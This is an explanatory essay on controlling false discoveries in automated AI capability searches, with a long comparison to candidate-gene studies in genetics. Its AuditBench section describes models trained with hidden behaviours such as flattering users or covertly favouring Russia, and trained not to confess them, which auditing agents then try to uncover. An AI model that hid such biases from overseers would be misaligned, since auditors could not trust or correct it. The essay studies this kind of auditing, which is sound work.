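# Controlling false discoveries in open-ended searches for AI capabilities

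## What counts as a discovery, and why searching produces false ones

In an open-ended capability search, researchers evaluate an AI model without deciding beforehand what to look for. One program, the searcher, proposes things that the model under study, the target model, might be able or tend to do. Each proposal is a candidate. The searcher sends the target model queries that bear on the candidate, and a judge (another model, or a few lines of code) scores the responses. At the end, the search reports the candidates that seem real. A single run can test thousands of candidates. With that many comparisons, some results will be striking by luck, and a search that reports only striking results will include them. Geneticists had the same problem when they scanned the genome for variants linked to disease.

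Most evaluations name a capability before collecting any data. A shop that wants a chatbot to answer Spanish emails collects 200 such emails, lets the model reply, and counts the acceptable replies. The shop learns something whether the count is high or low. By contrast, someone might spend an evening trying whatever comes to mind on a new chatbot, such as chess puzzles, limericks, train timetables, and a riddle in Latin. Three of sixty attempts go astonishingly well, and the person tells friends only about those three. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had a language model do this kind of exploring, arguing that fixed benchmarks miss whatever their makers did not think to include.

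### Three claims a search can make

The entry "solves logic riddles with many clues" in the final list could mean three things, which need very different evidence. It could mean that the target model solved such a riddle once (an existence claim), that it can solve such riddles reliably (a reliability claim), or that it tends to solve them more often under some condition, such as when the clues are in a numbered list, than it otherwise would (a tendency claim).

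One verified success settles an existence claim, and later failures cannot undo it. In the search that Lu and colleagues ran, for example, GPT-4o solved a 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle that they could not find online. The success must be verified because a guesser gets a four-option question right one time in four, and a careless judge can pass a wrong solution. However, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, a run of attempts with no success does not show that the true chance of success is zero.

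An agent can succeed at a task once without being able to do it reliably. In an example from *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), an agent that completes a flight rebooking 70% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34.3% chance (0.7³) of succeeding all three times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, with 20 attempts at each. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and all twenty times on 10.93%. Counting one success as a capability would therefore give about eight times as many tasks as the model completed on every attempt. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18 models on single attempts, fell less steeply, from 66.50% on one attempt to 47.53% on all twenty.

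An average success rate can mislead too. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts. If every task had that same success rate, the model would have succeeded twenty times in a row on about two tasks in a million. It did so on 10.93% of tasks, so the average mixes tasks the model has mastered with tasks it sometimes gets right, and anyone claiming reliability has to say which tasks the claim covers. Even a perfect record doesn't prove that a model always succeeds on a task, because a model with a true success rate of 86% will still produce twenty straight successes about one time in twenty.

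Wording also affects scores. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, gave seven small open models rephrased versions of eight benchmark tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, the original wording had systematically overstated or understated the model's performance, by as much as 15 percentage points. They conclude that a benchmark score is an inference about a capability and needs a stated theory of what that capability is. A search's claim that a model "can do X" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range of phrasings it covers.

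A claim about a model's tendency needs a comparison as well as a rate. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish failure cases, which are individual bad outputs, from failure modes, which are predictive relationships between inputs and outputs. A transcript in which a model gives an overconfident answer to a question in French is a failure case. It doesn't show whether French makes the model overconfident, since the same thing may happen just as often in English. Reporting a vivid example as a pattern is probably the easiest mistake for an automated search to make.

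### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which states that the candidate capability or behaviour is absent, or is no more frequent than some stated baseline. Madras and colleagues give the example that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. Rejecting the null hypothesis means claiming a discovery. Existence claims are special because their null hypothesis puts the chance of success at zero, so one genuine success disproves it. For reliability and tendency claims, favourable data are only unlikely under the null hypothesis, and unlikely results will turn up if one looks often enough.

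The p-value measures how unlikely. If T is the test statistic (here, the number of long summaries) and t is the value observed, then

p = P(T ≥ t, if the null hypothesis is true).

Suppose the model writes 8 long summaries in 20 tries. If the true rate were 20%, the probability of eight or more would be 0.032, so p = 0.032. The American Statistical Association warns in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis, here a true rate of 20%, so it doesn't measure how plausible that hypothesis is.

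The level of a test, α, is the p-value below which the tester will declare a discovery, and so the risk of a false positive that the tester accepts on each true null hypothesis. By convention α is usually 0.05. Power, written 1 − β, is the probability that the test detects an effect that is really there:

power = P(p ≤ α, if the effect is real).

Power depends on the size of the effect. A tester who requires at least 8 long summaries out of 20 will detect a model whose true rate is 50% about 87% of the time, but one whose true rate is 40% only 58% of the time. Overall power is hard even to define in an open-ended search, because nobody has a list of all the real behaviours to compare the discoveries against. Madras and colleagues instead count true discoveries for a given number of queries.

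With many tests there are two ways to keep score of errors. Let V be the number of false discoveries and R the number of all discoveries. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making any false discovery at all:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1).

To see how it grows, take m independent tests at level α, with every null hypothesis true. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. All of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, so the chance of at least one false positive is

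1 − (1 − α)^m.

At α = 0.05, the probability of at least one false positive is 64% for 20 independent tests and 99.4% for 100. Real candidates are seldom independent (tests of "solves riddles" and "solves logic puzzles" will tend to give the same result). Without independence, the probability can lie anywhere between α and mα, as the notebook page *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) notes. The expected number of false positives is mα whether or not the tests are independent.

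Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, thought the family-wise rate too strict for many purposes. They proposed to limit the expected share of errors among the discoveries:

FDR = E(V/R), with V/R counted as 0 when R = 0.

If every null hypothesis is true, any discovery is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of making at least one false discovery. Otherwise it is the same or lower, so a tester who controls only the false discovery rate can use a more lenient test and will find more. A capability search looks much like one of their examples, the screening of chemicals for possible drugs, where the aim is to find as many leads as possible without burdening the confirmatory phase with too many false ones.

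### How much of the list is false

Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are real, and each test has a significance level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8. On average, the tests detect 0.8 × 50 = 40 of the real candidates and also pass 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 candidates that are not real.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not real | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
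| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

The false share of the list is 47.5/87.5, or 54%, even though nobody cheated and every test worked as specified. The 5% is the chance that a candidate that is not real passes the test, whereas a reader of the list wants to know how many of the reported candidates are real.

For the general case, let π be the proportion of candidates that are real. Out of m candidates, mπ are real and the tests report m(1 − β)π of them. The other m(1 − π) yield mα(1 − π) false discoveries. Dividing the false discoveries by all discoveries gives

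false share = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π].

The number of candidates cancels. A longer search makes at least one false discovery nearly certain, but it leaves the false share where it was unless the extra candidates are worse bets than the earlier ones. (They may well be, once the searcher has used up its obvious ideas.)

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, works with the formula's complement, the positive predictive value. *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine* derives the formula from Bayes' rule as the false positive report probability. The formula divides one expected number by another, while the false discovery rate is the expectation of a ratio. The two nearly agree on a long list, and *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* describes an estimator built on that approximation. They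 differ when nothing is real, because the formula then gives 1 whatever the tester does. Benjamini and Hochberg rejected the ratio of expectations as a quantity to control for this reason.

To see which of the three quantities matters most, it helps to follow Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, and write the same relation as odds:

true discoveries : false discoveries = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − β) / α].

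In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 19 and the ratio of power to level is 16, which gives 16 true discoveries for every 19 false ones. Doubling the power would improve this ratio as much as halving the level or doubling the prior odds, but the three differ in how far they can be changed.

| Change to the example, all else equal | False share |
|---|---|
| None (level 0.05, power 0.8, 5% real) | 54% |
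| Power 1.0 | 49% |
| Power 0.2 | 83% |
| Level 0.01 | 19% |
| Level 0.001 | 2% |
| 50% of candidates real | 6% |
| 1% real | 86% |
| 0.1% real | 98% |

Raising power does the least to reduce the share of significant results that are false. Power cannot exceed 1, so at a level of 0.05 the ratio of power to level cannot exceed 20. Bayarri and colleagues point out that with prior odds below 1 to 20, a significant result is still more likely false than true. The proportion of real candidates affects the false share most, moving it between 6% and 98% over values that a search might plausibly meet, but the tester does not know this proportion and cannot set it.

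That leaves the significance level as the most effective thing the tester can change. A stricter level reduces power unless the tester also runs more queries, but the trade is usually a good one. In the novel-summary example, a search might test 1,000 candidates of the same form with 20 queries each, where the 50 real ones have a true rate of 50% and the rest have a true rate of 20%. If at least 8 long summaries out of 20 count as a discovery, the search reports about 43 real behaviours and 31 false ones. Raising the threshold to 11 reduces power from 87% to 41%, so the search finds only about 21 of the real behaviours. But the expected number of false discoveries drops to about 0.5, and the false share of discoveries falls from 41% to under 3%.

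The dependence on π also explains why searching produces false discoveries. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, did the same calculation for an experimenter whose ideas are right half the time and found that only 6% of the significant results would be false. When 10% of the ideas were right, the figure was 36%. Somebody who tests a capability named in advance generally has a reason to expect it, perhaps because an earlier model nearly had it. A searcher told to propose surprising behaviours is more like the experimenter with few good ideas, so its significant results deserve much less trust, even with the same test at the same level. How much less depends on what the searcher proposes. If it proposes ordinary skills of a strong model, it will often be right, but few people will find the results interesting.

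A genome screen has the same structure. Investigators test a very large number of variants, most of which they had no particular reason to suspect. Each variant has its own null hypothesis (no association with the disease), and only a few of those hypotheses are false. Ioannidis imagined a schizophrenia study with 100,000 variants, ten of them truly associated, a significance level of 0.05 and power of 60%. The formula then gives about 6 true discoveries and 5,000 false ones. *The genetic aspects of multiple sclerosis* puts the odds against any randomly chosen common variant even higher, at roughly 100,000 to 1, and infers that p-values between 5% and 0.1% will nearly always be false positives. Geneticists responded by lowering the significance level, commonly to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which *Using omics approaches to understand pulmonary diseases* explains as 0.05 divided by a million tests. They could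 do that division because they knew how many variants they were testing, but a searcher that invents its candidates as it goes doesn't know that number at the start.

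## How automated searches find capabilities, and how many findings survive a retest

Lu and colleagues published the prompts and settings for their search, Automated Capability Discovery, along with its results, so a reader can follow a candidate capability from the searcher's first proposal to the final report. The results are dated, since the main run used GPT-4o as searcher, target model and judge. But the procedure is simple, and it clearly shows where a search makes comparisons that nobody counts.

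### From proposal to report

The search keeps an archive of the tasks it has produced. Lu and colleagues seeded it with trivial ones, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!". In each round, which they call a generation, the searcher receives the code of an earlier task that the target model solved, along with summaries of other tasks, and proposes something new. Each proposal, called a task family, is a short Python program that contains two tasks testing the same skill, instructions for the target model, and a rule that scores each response 1 or 0. If code cannot check the response, as with a short story, the program passes it to the judge.

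The searcher then sees how the target model did on the draft and can revise the task up to five times. Some revisions fix bugs, and others adjust the difficulty, because a task that the target model solves easily reveals little. Every version that the target model attempts is another test, but the archive keeps only the last one. The revisions favour results that look interesting, which are not always passes, because the prompt tells the searcher that failure on a valid task is acceptable.

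The searcher also writes the scoring rule, and can change it after seeing the responses. Suppose a task asks for a limerick about gravity that mentions Newton, and the target model leaves Newton out. The searcher might decide the requirement was unfair and drop it, and the same limerick would then count as a success. The change may be reasonable, but the searcher has now tried two scoring rules and recorded only one of them.

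Each new task then goes through a novelty filter. A program finds the five archived tasks whose descriptions most resemble the new task's, and GPT-4o decides whether the new task is "interestingly new". The description includes whether the target model succeeded, and the prompt lists success as a factor to consider, so the filter can favour unexpected outcomes. For example, if the target model has solved four similar arithmetic tasks, the filter will probably discard a fifth that it also solves but may keep one that it fails.

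Of the 5,000 generations in the main run, 1,330 produced tasks that passed the filter. The other 3,670 aren't counted, although the target model may have attempted many of those tasks too. With up to five revisions per generation, as many as roughly 25,000 versions could have been tested. Correcting for the number of comparisons requires a figure somewhere between 1,330 and 25,000, which the archive alone doesn't provide.

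Lu and colleagues describe a discovered capability as something the target model "consistently solved", but their appendix sets the pass mark at 60% of five trials, or three successes. This is a lower standard than most readers would take "consistently" to mean, since a model that succeeds on half its attempts has a 50% chance of passing.

After the run, a clustering program sorted the 1,330 tasks into 25 groups. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 100% on groups such as recipes and legal texts to 54.8% on advanced mathematics. These rates depend on the measure used. For the same 34 tasks on step-by-step instructions, the researchers' table gives a success rate of 97.1% and the automatically written report gives 92.94%. The higher figure equals 33 out of 34, so it probably counts the tasks that reached the pass mark, while the lower one probably averages over trials. Both measures are legitimate,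 but a researcher who can choose which one to report has two chances to meet any threshold.

To write the report, the searcher goes through each group, picks up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures, and explains what makes each surprising. It then merges the explanations into a summary. Lu and colleagues chose the examples in their paper by hand. They had first asked survey participants to mark the surprising results, but the participants marked about 37% of the tasks. They had also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but its predictions often differed from their own views.

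A search that selects surprising results tends to collect errors, because a result can be surprising either when the target model has an unexpected ability or when something has gone wrong with the test. In one highlighted success, the task asked GPT-4o to describe a solid object from three views. The front view, a 4-unit-high square topped by a 3-unit-high triangle, is 7 units tall, but the side view is only 5, so no object fits both. GPT-4o described a pyramid, and the search recorded a surprising success at spatial reasoning. In another highlighted success, the task asked for a language suited to the "Resonants", a species that echolocates in a dark sea, but the printed answer describes the "Chromavores", who signal with quantum states on a gaseous planet. Unless the appendix pairs the wrong texts, the judge passed an answer to a different question.

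Lu and colleagues checked the search against human opinion. Survey participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked the target model's responses, and the automatic scores agreed with their marks with an F1 of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of automatic passes that people also passed and the share of human passes that the automatic scoring also passed, so perfect agreement would give 1. When the two disagreed, the automatic scoring more often passed an answer that people failed. On tasks that people rated as harder, the human pass rate fell steeply while the automatic pass rate hardly changed. The human marks are themselves a rough standard, because participants had at most two minutes per task, which is a short time to check a legal argument or a proof.

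The researchers also ran a shorter search of 500 generations from three different random starts and found a similar spread of topics each time. This is good evidence that the searcher keeps returning to the same topics. However, the researchers didn't retest individual findings on new queries in either the survey or the repeated searches, so there is little evidence about whether any particular result would replicate.

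### What guessing alone would add

Lu and colleagues did not correct for the number of tasks searched. In a hypothetical case, if all 1,330 tasks were four-option questions and the target model guessed every time, it would have a (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of answering correctly in all five trials of a given task. If five correct answers counted as a pass, the search would produce about one false finding (1,330/1,024 = 1.3) by luck.

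One false entry in such a long list matters little, but this result depends heavily on the strict pass mark and on counting every attempt.

| Rule for passing a task | Chance that a guesser passes | Expected false capabilities in 1,330 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Five of five, best of five versions | 0.5% | 6.5 |
| Six of ten | 2% | 26 |
| Three of five | 10% | 138 |
| Three of five, best of five versions | 42% | 560 |

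The three-of-five row uses Lu and colleagues' pass mark. If that mark covers both tasks of a family together, the six-of-ten row applies instead. The "best of five" rows show what happens if the searcher revises a task through up to five versions, stops when the target model passes, and records only the pass.

Discarded tasks have a similar effect. Even under the five-of-five rule, a model guessing on 5,000 tasks would pass about five by luck. If the novelty filter tends to keep tasks with surprising outcomes, most of those five could be among the 1,330 kept, and a calculation based only on the 1,330 would underestimate the number of lucky passes.

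The calculation also assumes that guesses are independent, but a language model's guesses may not be. A model that picks B whenever it can't answer a question will give the same answer in all five trials. Even if it can't answer any of the 1,330 questions, it will pass about one in four, or 332, with a perfect score. Repeating a question measures how consistent the answer is, so new questions are needed to distinguish knowledge from a habit of picking the same option.

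Pure guessing was probably a minor problem in the real search, because most tasks asked for free text and random text is rarely a correct answer. Partial ability is a more realistic source of lucky passes. A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will still pass at least three of five attempts about 16% of the time. The judge's mistakes were probably a bigger problem than either. If F1 is defined in the usual way, a score of 0.86 with a lean towards passing implies that people would have failed more than 14% of the answers that the automatic scoring passed.

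### Retesting the findings of five search methods

Madras and colleagues ran five search methods that use no statistical test or correction, then retested each finding with 100 fresh queries.

The simplest method is self-report, in which the searcher asks the target model to describe its own behaviour and sends no task queries. Uniform probing spreads its queries evenly over a fixed set of categories and turns the rate in each category into a claim. Repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but takes at least two responses to each query, and the searcher then writes up what it has seen. In adaptive red teaming, the searcher sends small batches of awkward queries and chooses each batch based on earlier responses. The investigator agent also adapts, but in several larger rounds, and it uses a log of every query and response to plan the next round and write its conclusions.

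Madras and colleagues gave the searchers two text tasks and three image tasks. In the text tasks, the searchers looked for dishes whose recipes come out longer in French than in English, and for topics on which the target model answers without hedging. In the image tasks, they looked for prompts that produce cats of a particular colour or an excess of right-handed people, and for visual patterns that the target model can or cannot mirror accurately. Budgets ranged from 400 queries for an image task to 900 for the recipe task.

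The researchers had no master list of real behaviours to check against, so they gave each finding to an agent that had not seen the search. They told this verifier to try to disprove the claim as well as prove it. It wrote 100 new queries, had the responses scored, and calculated a p-value. The researchers then estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) in two ways. The first counted a finding as false if its p-value exceeded 0.05. They preferred the second, the Storey estimator, which infers the number of false findings from how many p-values are large.

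The table gives the Storey estimates. The last three columns show the recipe task alone, with the same target model (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three searchers: Gemini 3.5 Flash itself, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks | Recipes, Gemini | Recipes, GPT-4o | Recipes, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Uniform probing | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
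| Repeated-sample probing | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

On the text tasks, about a quarter of the investigator agent's findings were false, as were nearly all the findings from self-report. The image tasks distinguish the methods less clearly. The investigator agent's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.37 to 0.69, which covers the estimates for all five methods, so the methods' order in the image column means little.

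No search method was best with every model. When Gemini searched for recipe patterns, adaptive red teaming was the second-worst method, with an estimated FDR of 0.83. When Claude did the search, it was easily the best, at 0.08. The investigator agent did better with Gemini than with Claude. This makes it hard to recommend one method in general or to quote a single error rate for a method. Madras and colleagues also used the same model to search and to verify, so changing the searcher changed the verifier too. Some of the difference between 0.83 and 0.08 could come from Gemini and Claude writing different retests.

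The estimated FDR also depended heavily on the subject matter. On the hedging task, it was 0.14 for the investigator agent and 0.15 for adaptive red teaming, but between 0.98 and 1.00 for the other three methods. Choosing queries in response to earlier answers seems to have helped a great deal on that task, but it helped much less with handedness, where the estimate was above 0.7 for every method.

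The four methods in which a language model writes up the findings reported an average of exactly 7.50 findings per run on every text task, with every searcher. They probably filled their lists to whatever maximum length the researchers set, and a searcher that always does this will report something even when there is nothing to find. Uniform probing, which derives its claims mechanically from observed rates, reported an average of only 1.90 findings per run on the hedging task, though none of them passed the retest.

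Longer lists also contained a larger share of errors. On the text tasks, 47% of all the investigator agent's findings failed the retest at the 0.05 cutoff, but the average failure rate per run was 38%. The per-run average is lower because it counts every run equally, and runs with longer lists tended to have higher failure rates. This pattern is consistent with a searcher listing its best ideas first and then padding the list with weaker ones.

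Some of the failed claims are plausible. In the mirror task, self-report produced the claim that gpt-image-2, an OpenAI image model, would fall below 90% accuracy on dense or fragmented patterns and on dark backgrounds. In the retest, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100. The investigator agent made a similar claim about Chinese characters, and the model succeeded on 95 of 100. Many image models would struggle to mirror such intricate patterns. The searchers seem to have reported what one would expect of image models in general, a mistake that is easy to miss when reading the list of claims.

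A failed retest doesn't prove that a finding was false. Suppose a searcher claims that a model does something more than half the time, and the true rate is 60%. With 100 queries, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects that the rate is above half only about 62% of the time. If the true rate is 55%, it does so about 24% of the time. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.05 cutoff can miss small effects, which is one reason they prefer the Storey estimator. For the investigator agent on text tasks, the cutoff gives an FDR of 0.38 and the Storey estimator gives 0.27. For self-report on image tasks, the Storey estimate is higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.52. By either measure, the FDRs of these uncorrected methods are far above the usual target of 5% or 10%.

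It's less clear how far these rates apply to searches for capabilities, because recipe length, hedging, cat colour and handedness are all tendencies. Only the mirror task tests what a model can do, and its estimates ranged from 0.41 for the investigator agent to 0.94 for self-report. More findings should survive a retest when a search mostly proposes ordinary skills. GPT-4o succeeded on about 88% of the trials in the search by Lu and colleagues, so most entries in that archive are probably real. The retest rates are a better guide to the surprising successes and failures in such an archive, which are the entries people want to read.

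### Models that report behaviours they do not have

Self-report did very badly in the retest, but it remains attractive because some behaviours appear only under rare conditions, and a searcher could send thousands of queries without triggering them. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested whether extra training could make the reports more accurate. They used eight versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples). Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as replying in French whenever a certain code word appeared in the prompt, and the eighth was a control without one.

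Kutsyk and Zieliński compared two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that make a model describe its own behaviour. The Introspection Adapter, from earlier work, learns from many models with known behaviours, and an auditor can then attach it to a new model. Their own adapter, SAR, learns from the fine-tuning data of the one model under study. They asked each model 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and a judge sorted the 500 answers.

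With the Introspection Adapter, 59% of all answers described a distinctive behaviour that did not match the one the model had learned. SAR reduced this to 29%. The improvement might be a little smaller than these figures suggest, because the rate fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 when six independent human and machine raters labelled the answers. These rates are shares of answers, so they are not directly comparable with the FDR estimates above, but the change is in the same direction.

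The errors were also consistent. For the model that switched to French on a code word, at least 99% of the Introspection Adapter's answers described some other behaviour. But it named the right behaviour on every question for a closely related model, which added French phrases to its English replies when the prompt contained some French. An auditor who didn't already know the answer would see two sets of equally confident reports, so agreement among repeated self-reports is poor evidence that they are true.

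The negative control ran the same procedure on a model with nothing to find except a harmless tendency to give thorough answers, the only trait it had acquired. Most of the Introspection Adapter's answers that missed this trait described quirks the model did not have. This matters especially for open-ended searches, because a searcher usually can't tell beforehand whether there is anything to find.

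Kutsyk and Zieliński's main measure counts a question as a success if any of its five answers names the hidden behaviour, which makes it more lenient than their hallucination rate. By this measure, SAR scored 0.66 on average and the Introspection Adapter 0.39. In their example, a model that names the behaviour in 45% of its answers scores 0.90. The measure is reasonable if the auditor can recognise the right answer on sight. Otherwise, the auditor must also investigate the wrong answers.

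### What AuditBench scores

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses even more generous scoring. The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. An investigator agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions the target model until the agent has generated 25,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent then names ten behaviours the model might be hiding. The run is a success if a judge finds that any of the ten matches the planted one.

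Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each set of tools. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

This rule doesn't penalise wrong guesses. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks. If each successful run with the best tool contained exactly one correct guess, 94% of all guesses made with that tool would have been wrong. Someone who had read the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without querying the model. An agent that has to think up its own guesses would succeed by luck much less often, but ten attempts still give it a considerably better chance than one. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the test also doesn't penalise a method that always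 claims to have found one.

AuditBench is meant to compare auditing tools by how often they lead to a known behaviour. In effect it measures power, which is possible because the researchers know what they planted. Madras and colleagues took their self-report, uniform probing and investigator methods from this work, and their retest adds a check on how many findings hold up. A method that produces many varied guesses might do well on AuditBench and, for the same reason, do badly in a retest.

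The AuditBench experiments provide some evidence that false leads can reduce the number of true discoveries, even when the scoring ignores wrong guesses. One tool, honesty steering, shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. Steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent then spent its effort on those confessions. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below what it achieved with chat alone.

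Some guesses that don't match the planted behaviour may still be true. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Llama 3.3 70B had quirks of its own before they planted anything, and an agent may correctly report one of those. The 94% is the share of guesses that missed the planted behaviour, and the share that is false could be much lower. Measuring that share would require testing each unmatched guess on fresh queries.

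## How genetics went from spurious associations to findings that replicate

Geneticists have retested far more of their findings than AI researchers have. From the 1990s they reported hundreds of links between particular genes and common diseases, mostly from small studies. From about 2005, they used much larger studies to check those links and to search the whole genome for new ones. Most of the new links have replicated, unlike most of the old ones. Researchers raised the standard of proof, enlarged their samples and tightened their rules on replication all within a few years, so the history doesn't directly show which change mattered most.

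### Variants, association studies and candidate genes

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion letters, written in a four-letter alphabet. A variant is a place where people's sequences differ. The most common kind is a single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a difference of one letter, such as a C in some people where others have a G. There are around 10 million common variants, meaning those whose rarer version has a frequency of more than a few percent, according to *The genetic aspects of multiple sclerosis*. Everyone inherits two copies of the sequence, one from each parent, and so carries zero, one or two copies of any given version of a variant. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use, in most cases, to make a protein. Variants occur both inside genes and in the long stretches between them.

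In an association study, researchers compare how often a version of a variant occurs in people with a disease and in people without it. In 2007, for example, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of more than 50 British research groups, compared about 2,000 people with coronary artery disease with 3,000 controls from the general population. At one SNP on chromosome 9, 55.4% of the patients' copies had a C, against 47.4% of the controls' copies. Geneticists usually express such a difference as an odds ratio:

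odds ratio = (0.554 / 0.446) / (0.474 / 0.526) = 1.38.

A ratio of 1 would mean no association. A ratio of 1.38 is a fairly large effect for a common disease, but the variant would be useless for diagnosis because nearly half the controls' copies also have the C.

Until the mid-2000s, reading genetic variants was slow and expensive, so researchers picked a gene they had some biological reason to suspect and tested one or a few variants in it. This is called the candidate-gene method. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) uses the best-known case as its example. That case began with the theory that the brain chemical serotonin has a role in depression. The gene SLC6A4 encodes the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells, and next to it is a repeated stretch of DNA, 5-HTTLPR, that comes in a long and a short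 version. This variant was common, possibly functional, and large enough to read cheaply. Early studies linked it to depression, but later ones had conflicting results.

### How the candidate genes fared

Such disagreement was normal. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Researchers had studied 166 of them at least three times, and only 6 of those had replicated consistently, which meant a positive result in at least 75% of the follow-up studies, according to *Genetics in psychiatry*.

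However, well over half of the other 160 associations had turned up again at least once. Luck is a poor explanation for so many repeats. If an association is not real and each follow-up has a 5% chance of a false positive, it takes 14 follow-ups to reach an even chance of at least one success. So either some of the associations were real but weak, or positive follow-ups were more likely to be published than negative ones. A later analysis of 301 studies covering 25 associations, which *Genetics in psychiatry* also describes, supports the idea that some were real. When the analysts pooled the follow-up studies, 8 associations held up, with modest effects.

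Even those 8 may include errors. Two concerned schizophrenia, with odds ratios of 1.12 and 1.07 and confidence intervals that barely excluded 1. Border and colleagues cite much larger, later studies that found no support for the candidate genes for schizophrenia.

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test variants across the whole genome, tested the old candidate genes more strictly. By August 2008, when the candidate literature was growing by over 7,000 papers a year, 100 GWAS papers had addressed earlier candidates. They reported 291 separate candidate associations with a p-value below 0.05, but only 41 with a p-value below 10⁻⁷. We can't calculate a success rate from the 41, because many of the papers mentioned only the candidates that passed some cutoff, and a weak but real effect could easily miss 10⁻⁷. The differences between diseases are more informative. Cancer and coronary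 artery disease both had huge candidate literatures, but no earlier candidate for either disease had a p-value below 10⁻⁷. The same studies did find new associations below that threshold.

Claims about depression have been checked most thoroughly. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to depression. Meta-analyses, which pool published results, covered 26 of these genes and gave a significant result for seven. Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that had at least ten published studies each, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, and registered their main analyses in advance. For 16 of the genes, most earlier work had focused on one variant, which they tested against eight measures of depression. For each variant, they also ran 32 tests of whether its effect depended on circumstances such as childhood abuse or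 poverty.

The significance level was 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrects for the number of variants but not for the many ways of testing each one. With 40 tests for each of the 16 variants, chance alone would produce about two positive results among the 640 tests. Only one result passed. Each copy of one version of a variant in the gene COMT was associated with a 1.7% lower score for current symptoms. The 16 included five of the seven genes with significant meta-analyses, and none of those five passed. Pooling the published studies had evidently not helped much, probably because they were a biased selection.

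Defenders of candidate genes objected that very large studies measure depression crudely. Border and colleagues tested this objection in two ways. In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of 1.66, so the measure was good enough to detect a known cause. They also simulated an extreme case in which a coin toss decided half the diagnoses. Even then, their sample would almost always have detected any effect that an older study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of detecting.

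They then took the 16 strongest associations from an independent GWAS of depression and tested them in their own sample at the same lenient threshold. Three passed, within the range of two to seven they had expected given the test's power. None of the 16 candidate variants passed on the same measure of depression. One candidate gene, DRD2, may be an exception. When the researchers combined all the variants in each gene, DRD2 passed a strict genome-wide threshold in one dataset but showed no association in the other.

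### Five reasons for the failures

The samples were far too small to detect effects of the size that exist. The strongest signal in a GWAS of depression with 135,458 patients had an odds ratio of 1.044, and Border and colleagues report that detecting it with 80% power at the 0.05 level would take about 34,100 people. They also cite a review of 103 studies, published between 2000 and 2009, of how candidate genes interact with the environment in psychiatric conditions. The median sample in those studies was 345 people, which would give about 6% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.044. A significant result would then be only about 1.2 times as likely with a real effect of that size as with no effect, so it should barely have changed a well-informed reader's mind. About a fifth of the significant results for such an effect would also have pointed in the wrong direction. Researchers at the time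 expected much larger effects, for which a few hundred people might have been enough.

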